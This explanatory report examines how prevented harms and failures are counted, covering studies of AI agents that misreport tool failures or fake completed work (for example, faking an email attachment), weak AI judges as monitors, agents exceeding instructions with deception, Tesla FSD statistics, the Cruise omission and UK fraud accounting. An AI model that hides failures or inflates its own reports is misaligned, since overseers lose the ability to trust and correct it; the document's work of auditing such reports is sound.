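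These findings apply to claims of prevented harm only by inference. Such claims may be less reliable than the reports in these experiments, because no record directly contradicts a false statement about what would have happened. The agent gets no signal that a danger was imaginary, just as Gemini 2.5 Flash got no signal that its tool had failed. On the other hand, agents in most of these studies misreported after failing at their task, and an agent that notices a danger along the way usually hasn't failed.

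A company could measure how often an agent's claims to have prevented harm are true. On a test copy of its systems, it could plant 50 scheduled jobs that would delete live data and 50 that look alarming but delete only temporary files. Suppose the agent claims to have prevented data loss in 45 of the dangerous cases and 20 of the harmless ones. Then 45 of its 65 claims, or 69 percent, are true. But dangerous jobs are much rarer in practice. If only 50 of every 1,000 alarming jobs are dangerous, an agent that makes claims at the same rates will make 45 true claims and 380 false ones, so only 11 percent will be true.

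### Why agents misreport

Missing information is clearly part of the explanation. Sethi and colleagues found that an agent reports a failure far more reliably when a tool signals it. They also instructed the agent to begin each answer with a line stating whether the tool had returned a usable value, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1 percent to 0.9 percent.

But agents also hide failures they have been told about. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the broken tools returned error messages, and the logs contain notes such as "No results found!" followed by a definite answer. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from several options. When the researchers dropped that requirement, one DeepSeek model hid the problem in 48 percent of cases, down from 88 percent. Telling the agent not to guess and to report anything unusual helped about as much, but three models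 still hid problems in 25 to 50 percent of cases.

Guo and colleagues suspect that training rewards answers that look helpful and complete. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent had to forward a return label by email but couldn't read the attachment, so it wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, and reported that it had sent the label. It scored higher on task completion than an agent that admitted the problem. Training a model on such scores would teach it to fake attachments it can't read.

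There is also direct evidence that rewards affect how models assign blame. Li and colleagues trained a small model partly by rewarding correct diagnoses of failures. In 5 percent of cases on the financial questions, the model blamed circumstances when it was the participant but blamed the agent when it was the auditor. Without that reward, the figure was 17 percent.

A weaker explanation is that models imitate people. Li and colleagues think models inherit the bias from human writing, which is full of excuses. But the studies disagree on how closely models resemble people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that models, even more than people, judged identical outputs differently depending on who had produced them. Okada and colleagues found a smaller bias than in people, and it came from the other partner. GPT-5.1 blamed itself 95 percent of the time,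 which few people would do.

None of these explanations requires the agent to intend to mislead anyone. Tekofsky reports that across 16 models, the Village's organizers never found an agent that stated in its reasoning that it meant to lie and then did so. This doesn't rule out deliberate lying, since an agent's written reasoning may leave things out. Someone checking a report would look at the same records either way, so they don't need to settle whether the agent meant to lie.

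### Checking a report line by line

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's billing system ends a night's work with this report:

1. I found a scheduled job that was about to delete 12,000 invoices.
2. I switched the job off at 1:48 a.m., before it ran.
3. I confirmed that all the invoices are intact.
4. This prevented the permanent loss of billing records.
5. A storage fault delayed the rest of the task.

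The first step is to separate what happened from what would have happened. Line 4 is the prevented-harm claim, and it combines two predictions, that the job would have deleted the invoices and that nobody could have restored them. The other four lines describe events, although line 1 also includes a prediction and line 5 also includes a cause.

Next, the company should compare those four lines with logs that the scheduler, the database and the storage service keep themselves. The agent's transcript isn't enough. In one of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GLM 5.3 FlashX wrote fake tool output into its answer, including invented return numbers. To find damage, Kaya and colleagues advise comparing the data before and after the agent acts instead of relying on its report.

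| Line | What the records show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The job was about to delete invoices | An engineer had entered a wrong date the day before. The job was due at 2:00 a.m. and its settings covered 12,000 invoices. | True |
| 2. The agent switched it off | The scheduler logged the command at 1:48 and no run at 2:00. | True |
| 3. The agent confirmed that the invoices are intact | The agent's query returned "success" and an empty result. A new count finds every invoice. | The invoices are intact, but the agent hadn't confirmed it |
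| 5. A storage fault caused the delay | The storage service was working. It rejected the agent's requests because they contained a wrong folder name. | False |

A separate reviewer, either an engineer or another AI model, should then judge line 4, with access to the systems as well as the transcript. Advani found that AI judges were poor at spotting false claims of success from transcripts, apparently because they treated confident closing messages as evidence. When the best judge flagged a tenth of the conversations, it caught 13 percent of the false claims, barely more than random flagging would have. The reviewer should therefore work out what would have happened before reading the agent's account.

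In this case, the reviewer restores a copy of the billing system as it was at 1:48 and lets the job run. The job deletes all 12,000 invoices, so the agent did prevent a deletion. But a backup from 1:00 a.m. contains all of them, and restoring them takes 40 minutes. The company keeps backups for 14 days, and its staff have always noticed missing invoices within six days, so the loss would very probably not have been permanent.

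If the reviewer is an AI model, the company can use the method of Li and colleagues and ask it the same question twice, once as the agent that did the work and once as an outside auditor. If the answers differ, a person should decide.

The last step is for the company to require the same details for failures as for successes: what happened, what it affected, what would have happened otherwise, and which record proves it. The agent's report gives a time, a number of invoices and a consequence for its success, but only one vague sentence about the delay. The reviewer should also look for failures that the agent left out. Here the scheduler's settings show that the job also erased expired card details every night. When the reviewer notices this six days later, the system still holds the details of 900 customers that it should have deleted.

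A corrected report would read:

> At 1:48 a.m. the agent switched off a job that an engineer had set up wrongly. The job would have deleted 12,000 invoices. Staff would probably have noticed the loss within six days and restored the invoices in 40 minutes. Switching off the job also left the expired card details of 900 customers in the system for six days. The agent used the wrong folder name, which delayed the rest of the task by three hours.

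The agent still gets credit for stopping the deletion. But anyone who relied on its original report would have looked for a storage fault that didn't exist and left the card details where they were.

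## Checking which events were reported

The billing agent's original report left out the expired card details. Companies can also leave events out of published safety records, often without stating anything false, because they choose which events to count and what to compare them with.

Tesla's statistics for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, show how much those choices matter. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates on most kinds of road, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The statistics cover privately owned cars with a person at the wheel, unlike Waymo's, which cover a driverless fleet.

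### Seven, nine or ten times safer

In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief said that a car using FSD was ten times safer. Tesla changed its method that November and published its first detailed figures. According to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, FSD users in North America drove about 5 million miles per major collision, about seven times the average American driver's 699,000. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports a later count of 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million. Motorhead reports that by November 2026 Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

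In these figures, a major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another single-use safety device. The car reports it automatically, and Tesla counts it regardless of fault if FSD was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. For the national average, Tesla divided the miles that all American vehicles drive by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one car was towed away, using a federal estimate of those crashes.

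Tesla had no matching federal figure for minor collisions, so it estimated one by multiplying the national average for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas. If the national figure for major collisions is three times too high, the estimate for minor collisions is too. The claim of about seven times fewer minor collisions therefore does little to confirm the claim about major ones.

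Tesla also says FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year in the United States. That is about 85 percent of the roughly 38,000 people who die on American roads each year, so Tesla seems to have applied its result for airbag crashes to deaths. Reuters (2026) reports that the estimate assumes FSD-equipped Teslas would replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles. Tesla doesn't publish the number of deaths in crashes involving FSD.

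### The senators' letter

In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's figures. Their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) draws on the Reuters investigation, for which 11 traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's method and ten considered it misleading marketing.

The largest problem is that Tesla compares its own airbag crashes with other vehicles' crashes that required a tow. Many crashes too mild to set off an airbag still require a tow, so Tesla counts only its more severe crashes but a broader set of everyone else's. The federal data also include crashes in which airbags went off. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, used those crashes in an analysis for Reuters and found that Teslas went about three times as far between crashes, not ten times. That result covers both FSD and Tesla's older Autopilot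 system, as the original claim did. If the same correction applies to Tesla's later claims, seven times as far becomes about two times, and nine becomes a little under three.

Tesla says the other federal sources fit worse because one consists mostly of crashes with only property damage and another covers only deaths. This is a good reason to use the data on towed vehicles, but not to ignore the airbag crashes in that data. Tesla also points out that many crashes go unreported, but this probably matters less for crashes that need a tow truck.

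The senators also object that Tesla compares new cars with old ones. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, and the average American vehicle is 12.8. Swiss Re's data implied a 20 percent correction for recent models, which would reduce the corrected benefit from about 2.1 times to 1.7.

Tesla's data can also omit crashes. Tesla acknowledges that it may not receive data if a car has poor reception or its communications are damaged. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman writes that he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. A few missing crashes would hardly change the overall rate, since adding 20 would reduce the distance per major collision only from 5.3 million miles to 5.2 million. But if all 20 were fatal, they could be a large share of the deaths. Tesla argues that a car's sensors can't detect whether anyone died. Koopman replies that Tesla could use lawsuits,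 its own insurance claims and the injury reports it must send NHTSA.

### Five seconds or thirty

An attribution window is the period after someone switches a system off during which a crash still counts as the system's. Tesla uses five seconds, while NHTSA requires companies to report crashes within 30 seconds of the system being in use. Tesla says its window allows for the time drivers need to recognize a hazard and take control. Koopman objects that drivers can take much longer than that to respond to an unexpected danger. If FSD drifts towards oncoming traffic, and the driver takes over, swerves back, loses control and hits a tree eight seconds later, Tesla must report the crash to NHTSA but doesn't count it as an FSD crash in its own statistics.

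A hypothetical fleet shows how much this can matter. Its cars drive 100 million miles with a driver-assistance system on and 100 million with it off, and they have 64 crashes. In 10 crashes, the system is on at impact. In 6, the driver switched it off within the five seconds before impact, and in 8, between five and 30 seconds before. The other 40 are unrelated to the system.

| Window | Crashes counted as the system's | Crashes counted as the driver's | System's rate per million miles | Driver's rate per million miles | Apparent benefit |
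|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 24 | 40 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1.7 times safer |
| 5 seconds | 16 | 48 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 3.0 times safer |
| None | 10 | 54 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 5.4 times safer |

Shortening the window from 30 seconds to five nearly doubles the apparent benefit, even though the crashes are the same. Each crash reassigned from the system to the driver lowers the system's crash rate and raises the driver's. In a comparison with a national average, only the system's rate would change, so the effect would be smaller.

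A longer window isn't automatically fairer. Someone might switch the system off after leaving a highway and run a red light 20 seconds later for unrelated reasons. The company can estimate how often that happens. At 36 mph, a car covers a quarter of a mile between the fifth second and the thirtieth. If drivers switched the system off 5 million times, they drove 1.25 million miles in those intervals, and at their usual rate of 0.40 crashes per million miles they would have had

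$$1.25 \times 0.40 = 0.5$$

crashes. They had eight, so most of those crashes were probably connected with the switch-off. That still doesn't prove the system caused them, because drivers may switch it off when the road becomes difficult. Engineers would have to replay the eight crashes to find out. Tesla could let readers judge for themselves by publishing its results for both windows.

Collision counts miss takeovers that prevent a collision, however long a window before impact they use. Former Tesla employees told Reuters about videos in which drivers took over at the last second after FSD failed to recognize pedestrians in crosswalks. Reuters didn't see the videos, but if the descriptions are right, the drivers prevented collisions, and these events don't appear in Tesla's collision figures.

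### Teslas compared with Teslas

Tesla's main defence is that its case doesn't depend on the national average, because it also compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. It calls comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid".

This comparison is better because it counts only airbag crashes on both sides and the cars are more alike. The missing data also matter less, since a manually driven Tesla that loses its communications in a crash can't transmit a report either.

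Comparing FSD users with other Tesla drivers also yields a much smaller benefit. In the November 2025 highway figures, FSD users drove 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the average American. Koopman calculated that they drove only 1.8 times as far as Tesla owners driving manually with active safety features. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, gives North American results for three other kinds of road.

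| Road | Fewer major collisions with FSD than in manual driving | Manual rate divided by FSD rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial roads | 69% | 3.2 |
| Urban collector roads | 50% | 2.0 |
| Local streets | 40% | 1.7 |

Even on arterial roads, the benefit is less than half of what Tesla's headline figures imply.

Some of this benefit may come from where and when people use FSD. Tesla tells European regulators that it didn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that its results aren't causal estimates. Yet it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable" on its American website.

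Suppose that on one kind of road, easy miles have 0.1 major collisions per million and hard miles have 0.5, whoever is driving. Manual driving is half easy and half hard, so its rate is 0.30. If owners use FSD on easy miles 90 percent of the time, and it has no effect on safety, its rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.14,$$

which is 53 percent lower. Selection of this strength could explain Tesla's results on local streets and urban collectors. It couldn't explain the result on arterials, because even if owners used FSD only on easy miles, the rate would be 0.10, or 67 percent lower. So either FSD helps on arterials or the difference between easy and hard miles is larger than in this example. It could be larger, since Koopman mentions reports that FSD switches itself off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too.

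An experiment would be more convincing. Tesla could offer a free trial of FSD to a random half of the owners who don't have it, then compare all crashes in the two groups, whether FSD was on or off. Nobody would have to choose an attribution window, and it wouldn't matter which miles people drove with FSD. Tesla says its American customers drive more than 30 billion miles a year manually, so it has enough cars for a large trial.

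Even a perfect experiment would measure the software and an attentive driver together. Tesla tells European regulators that its collision rates are low partly because drivers can take over. Yet Elon Musk, its chief executive, told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla would look closely at its safety statistics and then, within a month or two, essentially allow people to text while driving. Statistics from drivers who are supposed to watch the road can't show what would happen if they were texting.

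### After the letter

NHTSA told Reuters that it was reviewing the letter (Kirkham, 2026, *US senators ask for review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' safety data*). The senators wanted answers by early July, but the agency doesn't appear to have published any. In May it had referred Reuters's questions about Tesla's claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment and had taken no enforcement action against Tesla. NHTSA has upgraded a separate investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility, which covers nine crashes, one of them fatal.

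The number of reported crashes has risen. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026. Four were fatal, and nobody had publicly connected those four with FSD or Autopilot. Motorhead counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of the year. Its percentages imply that there were about 350 a year earlier.

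These counts alone don't show that FSD became more dangerous, because people also used it more. The share of miles driven off the highway also rose, from 36 to 42 percent. According to Tesla's national figures, major collisions are about three times as frequent per mile there, so this shift would raise the overall rate by about 7 percent. The rest of the increase must come from more driving or from a worse rate on the same roads. Motorhead concludes that crashes rose faster than miles, but its crash counts include Autopilot, and NHTSA doesn't collect the mileage needed to check this conclusion.

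### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Then it pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise said publicly that a human driver had hit the pedestrian first and that its own car had braked hard, but didn't mention the dragging. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the day after the crash. At the meetings, employees tried to play a video, expecting officials to see the dragging for themselves. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it, and nobody from Cruise pointed it out.

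Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and a preoccupation with correcting news reports that Cruise's car had caused the crash. It didn't find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. But Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

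Cruise was right that the other driver started the crash. The first impact with its car might have happened with a human at the wheel too, which would make it harm either way. The software caused the dragging, which Cruise omitted. A record that listed each crash once, with a single cause, would also have left out the dragging. Crashes with several stages need a separate entry for each harm, each with its own comparison to a human driver.

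### What companies have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order, under which Cruise filed that report, covers crashes involving automated driving and the more serious crashes involving driver assistance. Similar reporting duties now exist for other kinds of AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 for many systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Most providers may therefore not have to comply yet.

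| Rule | What companies must report | Near misses | Rescues | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order | Crashes | No | Only if a crash follows anyway | No |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches and loss of control | A few | No | No |
| Article 73 | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major damage | No | No | No |

SB 53 does cover one important kind of near miss. Even if nobody was harmed, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But these rules would not normally cover an agent that an engineer stops just before it deletes a hospital's records.

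*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU doesn't require authorities to combine or publish the reports they receive. The EU has a separate reporting duty for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and New York's RAISE Act will add one for frontier developers in 2027. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI incidents, so most AI systems weren't covered by any such rule.

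The senators want NHTSA to collect mileage, fleet size and incidents without a crash, such as blocking emergency vehicles. They also want to know why it lets Tesla redact details of its crashes, which they say no other company regularly does. The agency had described the order in May 2026 as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. That purpose is legitimate, since NHTSA can order a recall over one dangerous fault without knowing the fleet's mileage. But reports of incidents without a crash would also help with early warning. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that in July the agency's head told self-driving companies to fix a "clear pattern" of interfering with emergency vehicles.

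NHTSA also plans a rule that would identify measures for tracking safety outcomes, according to the Office of Management and Budget. The rule would apply to automated driving systems, so it wouldn't cover supervised FSD.

Without exposure, a count of reports is hard to interpret, because

$$\text{reports} = \text{exposure} \times \text{rate of harm} \times \text{share of harms reported}.$$

Suppose reports of harm from a coding agent triple in a year. If people used it twice as much and the share of harms they reported rose from 20 to 30 percent, the rate of harm per use didn't change, since 2 × 1.5 = 3.

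Better disclosure can also make a company look worse. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database, compiled from news reports, for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all the increase appears to come from a few entries that each cover many people, including one based on OpenAI's own statement about its users. A company that had published nothing would have added far less to the count.

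### Failures are easier to see

AI incident databases record harms that happened. A harm that an AI system prevented usually leaves nothing for a journalist to report, so these databases can make a system look worse than it is.

Lehner and Yeo (2025) argue in *When is using AI the rational choice?* that one crash in San Francisco, involving a mistake no human driver would have made, outweighed Cruise's safety statistics. A study the month before had found that Cruise's cars caused 94 percent fewer crashes than human ride-hail drivers. After the crash, California suspended Cruise's permits and General Motors took the cars off the road everywhere. About a year later, General Motors stopped funding the business.

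Cruise isn't the best example, though, because California's regulators suspended it partly for misrepresenting safety information. They had reason to distrust its favourable statistics after it failed to mention the dragging, which was the worst part of the crash. The outcome might have been different if Cruise had disclosed it on the first day.

Lehner and Yeo make a stronger case with an invented hospital where radiologists use AI to look for cancer. The AI helps them find some cancers they would have missed but causes them to miss others. Missed cancers lead to reviews and lawsuits, while hardly anyone investigates a correct diagnosis. Lehner and Yeo assume that reviewers discover 80 percent of the misses caused by the AI and 1 percent of the cases where it helped find a cancer.

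| | Per 1,000 patients | Discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found only because of the AI | 25 | 0.25 |
| Cancers missed only because of the AI | 10 | 8 |

The AI helps find 15 more cancers, but the hospital learns of eight misses per 1,000 patients and only one find per 4,000. Lehner and Yeo then add up the value of each outcome to the hospital. When they count only whether diagnoses are right, the hospital's score rises from 0.18 without the AI to 0.40 with it. When they also count the consequences of discovered misses and finds, such as lawsuits and good publicity, the score with the AI falls to 0.15, so a hospital that protects its own interests would reject the AI even though it helps patients.

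The hospital drops the AI in this example because reviewers discover its misses more often than its finds. If they discovered the finds as often as the misses, the score would be 0.25 and the hospital would keep the AI. The result also depends on the assumption that a discovered miss hurts the hospital six times as much as a discovered find helps it. That may be realistic for a hospital facing lawsuits, but the numbers are made up, as Lehner and Yeo say.

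Developers therefore have a good reason, beyond self-promotion, to publish the harms their systems prevented. The hospital, for instance, could take a random sample of the scans on which the AI correctly found cancer and ask radiologists who haven't seen its output to reread them. On Lehner and Yeo's numbers, radiologists would have missed about 16 of every 100 of these cancers without the AI. The hospital should have the scans on which the AI missed cancer reread in the same way, mixed in with other scans so that the radiologists don't know what to look for. Lehner and Yeo warn that experts who already know about a tumour may wrongly believe they would have spotted it, and blame the AI for missing a cancer they would have missed too.

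## Putting prevented harms and failures in one account

Counts of prevented harms and failures can be usefully compared only if they follow the same rules. Suppose a company's software agent carries out 100,000 tasks in a year on customers' databases. If the company's staff did this work alone, they would cause 100 harms, such as lost or exposed data. The agent stops 500 actions that staff had requested or scheduled, 60 of which would have caused harm. The other 40 of the 100 harms still happen. The agent also makes 50 dangerous mistakes. Supervisors catch 30 of them, and the other 20 cause harm.

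### Two accounts of the same year

The company can report this year in two very different ways.

| | Asymmetric account | Equal account |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 500 actions blocked | 60 harms prevented |
| Damage from the agent's mistakes | No system failures, 20 operator errors | 20 harms caused |
| Mistakes that supervisors caught | Not reported | 30 rescues |
| Harms that staff alone would also have caused | Not reported | 40 |
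| Net reduction in harm | Not reported | 40 |

In the asymmetric account, the company attributes the 20 damaging mistakes to operator error because a supervisor had approved each one. It counts every block as a success without checking what the blocked action would have done. Readers will probably conclude that 20 harms happened, when the true number is 60.

The net reduction is 40 harms, which is the 100 expected from staff minus the 60 that happened. Without supervisors, all 50 of the agent's mistakes would have caused harm.

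| Who does the work | Harms | Reduction compared with staff alone |
|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 100 | |
| Agent with supervisors | 40 + 20 = 60 | 40 |
| Agent without supervisors | 40 + 50 = 90 | 10 |

Three-quarters of the benefit therefore depends on the supervisors. Readers could not learn this from the asymmetric account, which mentions supervisors only when they fail.

A comparison with staff working alone isn't enough to show it either. Staff wouldn't have made the 30 mistakes that supervisors caught, and no damage followed, so these cases count as no harm with or without the agent. They matter only in a comparison with the same agent unsupervised. A company that uses supervisors needs to report both comparisons.

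### Decisions that go wrong

A manager who reads the asymmetric account might decide to give the agent more autonomy. Removing the operators would add 30 harms, but it looks like a way to prevent 20 because the account shows 20 operator errors and no system failures. If the company also expanded to a million tasks a year, it would have about 900 harms instead of 600.

Cutting back on review looks just as attractive. Suppose the average harm costs $10,000 and the supervisors cost $200,000 a year. In the asymmetric account, the company is paying $200,000 for 20 errors. In the equal account, the supervisors save $300,000 in damage, which is $100,000 more than they cost. The company might still find savings. For example, if all 30 rescues came from the 5 percent of tasks that involve deleting data, it could stop reviewing the rest, but only if it had recorded where the rescues happened.

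An insurer could also misprice a policy covering damage from the agent's mistakes. It should expect claims of $200,000 a year with supervisors and $500,000 without them. An insurer that believed there had been no system failures would charge far too little. Even one that knew about all 20 harms would undercharge if the company dropped its supervisors after signing. The insurer should therefore ask about rescues and perhaps make review a condition of the policy.

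### Reports that would look good either way

Incident records also serve as evidence in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. It agreed, but wrote that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations."

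How much a clean record should reassure anyone depends on how likely the same record would be if the system were unsafe. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} \times \frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{unsafe})}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A report with a ratio of 10 makes the odds that the system is safe ten times higher, and a report with a ratio of 1 leaves those odds unchanged.

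Under the asymmetric account, a company that blames whoever approved an action would report "no system failures" whether the agent made 50 dangerous mistakes or 5,000. The report is therefore not evidence for either number over the other (its likelihood ratio is 1).

Incomplete records are a less extreme case. Suppose a safe agent causes one serious incident a year on average and an unsafe one causes five, and a reader initially thinks the company's agent is equally likely to be either. The company then reports a year with no serious incidents.

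| Share of incidents that get recorded | Chance of a clean record if safe | Chance of a clean record if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the agent is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37% | 0.7% | 55 | 98% |
| 50% | 61% | 8% | 7.4 | 88% |
| 20% | 82% | 37% | 2.2 | 69% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

A short record without incidents is also weak evidence of safety. If an unsafe model would cause a major incident once a year on average, it would have an 89 percent chance of getting through its first six weeks without one. Six weeks without a major incident therefore favors the model being safe over its being unsafe by a likelihood ratio of at most 1.12. METR was right to treat the weeks of public use as only one part of the argument.

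Some real records have been close to the bottom row of the table. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of flagged messages. An empty log from that period would have been no evidence against misuse by contractors. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. That search was much better evidence than the log because it could have found misuse.

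The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic ran a test in which its AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. Anyone who asked about such incidents before then would have heard that there were none.

The same reasoning applies to lists of known incidents, because an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to be listed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its instructions and used some deception, but none in which it effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. METR's conclusion that routine monitoring could have caught all 25 is true of those cases, but may not hold for unlisted ones.

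### What developers disclose

Most agent developers publish too little for anyone to count prevented harms and failures by the same rules. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and gave the developers four weeks to correct it. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent.

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
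| Safety entries with no public information | 135 of 240 |
| Agents with no published internal safety results | 25 of 30 |
| Agents with no information on third-party testing | 23 of 30 |
| Agents with safety documentation specific to the agent, not just its underlying model | 4 of 30 |
| Agents with known incidents or security concerns | 8 of 30 |

The other 22 agents may have had no incidents, or nobody may have published them. Staufer and colleagues describe a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general principles but disclose the evidence selectively. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey, also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. The newer survey covers whether agents ask for approval before risky steps, such as payments, but not how often users refuse. Without the number of refusals,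 outsiders can't estimate how often asking for approval prevented harm.

The surveys cover the period up to the end of 2025, and a few developers have since disclosed much more. According to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. The report left him slightly more positive about the company, assuming it hadn't left out the worst. This seems reasonable, because a company choosing only flattering facts would probably have omitted these.

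The August report also gives monitoring figures, which rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarizes. An automated monitor checks roughly half of the text that Anthropic's agents process, and researchers review about 50 of the flagged cases by hand each week. These figures describe coverage and effort, but counting prevented harms would also require knowing how many of the 50 cases were dangerous and how many someone stopped in time.

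### How Britain counts prevented fraud

The British government has spent years on a similar problem, because its departments claim to have saved money by preventing fraud. The Public Sector Fraud Authority collects these claims and divides them by the kind of evidence behind them. The amounts in the table come from the authority's *Cross-Government Fraud Landscape Report 2022/23 and 2023/24* (2026), and the required evidence comes partly from the UK government's *Fraud Loss Measurement Framework*.

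| Claim | Evidence required | Claimed in 2023/24 |
|---|---|---|
| A department stopped a payment after detecting fraud or error | A record of the payment | £159 million |
| Fraud or error would have continued if nobody had detected it | Evidence that this was more probable than not, and agreed assumptions about how long it would have lasted | £201 million |
| A new control reduced fraud or error | Measurements before and after the change | £53 million |

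Since 2022/23, a panel of outside experts has had to approve the method behind every estimated saving before a department can report it. Departments can also no longer claim errors prevented by their ordinary business checks. In the first year under these rules, reported prevention fell by 40 percent, from £334 million to £201 million, which the Authority attributes mainly to the rule change. The drop shows how much a total can depend on what departments are allowed to count. The missing savings may still have been real, since ordinary checks do prevent errors. The Authority warns readers not to compare prevention figures from before and after the change.

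The UK government's *Fraud Prevention Savings Framework* (2026), developed with Australia and an international forum, sets out the method in more detail. A department has to estimate what would have happened without the new control, explain how the control changed that, and calculate the difference over a limited period, generally no more than two years unless there is evidence for a longer one. It should later check whether its assumptions were right. A panel that includes specialists such as economists and statisticians keeps a bank of approved methods that other departments can reuse.

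The framework also deals with overlapping controls. Suppose a new check prevents 20 percent of fraud losses, and investigators can recover 20 percent of the rest. The investigators now recover 16 percent of the original losses, because only 80 percent remain. The total reduction is 36 percent, but adding the two figures would give 40.

The UK government's *Government efficiencies and savings (2022/23)* (2025) explains that counter-fraud teams must submit detailed evidence for their claims. An internal board signs off the evidence, and then the government's audit agency checks a sample chosen according to risk. The agency rates the claims in four categories, and the government publishes only those in the top two.

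These rules would improve most claims about AI agents. The company in the example couldn't report its 500 blocks as prevented harms without an approved method for deciding what each blocked action would have done. It also couldn't take credit forever for one repair. If the agent fixed a faulty script that deleted files every night, the company could claim only the deletions that would have happened before staff found the fault themselves.

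But the British system has weaknesses that an AI company shouldn't copy. The Authority says the value of a stopped payment can be "evidenced with certainty," but only the amount is certain, because a bank or a later check might have stopped the payment anyway. The framework calls for the cost of each control, but it doesn't appear to require a count of the honest claimants it wrongly refused. Its totals are more like the gross count of 60 harms the agent prevented than the net figure of 40.

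Headline figures can also combine prevented losses with money recovered after it was lost. The Public Sector Fraud Authority (2026) reports more than £480 million in audited benefits for 2024/25, which includes both. Its achievements include cancelling 21,979 disabled parking permits whose holders had died, but a cancellation prevents misuse only if somebody would have gone on using the permit.

Calculations should be checked even when they follow an official method. The framework's worked example puts the losses prevented by a new claims process at $54.53 million in one passage and $62.28 million in another. The four yearly figures add up to $62.28 million, and the lower total seems to leave out the first year.

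### Rules for a sound report

Before the year begins, the company should define a harm and choose its comparison cases and unit of exposure, much as the RAVE checklist advises for self-driving cars. Anthropic has promised to publish findings about its models' behaviour regularly, "with clear criteria for what we report and when we report it." If a company changes its criteria, it should recalculate the previous year's figures so that readers can compare the two years.

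The same attribution rule should apply to successes and failures. In the example, the agent prevented a harm if staff working alone would have caused it, and caused a harm if they would not have. If a supervisor approved the action, the company can apply the test of information, time and authority to that approval. It should record the result beside the harm, but keep the harm in the agent's column.

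The report should give exposure by type of task, because 100,000 formatting jobs are much safer than 100,000 deletions. It should also count rescues and explain how the company identified them.

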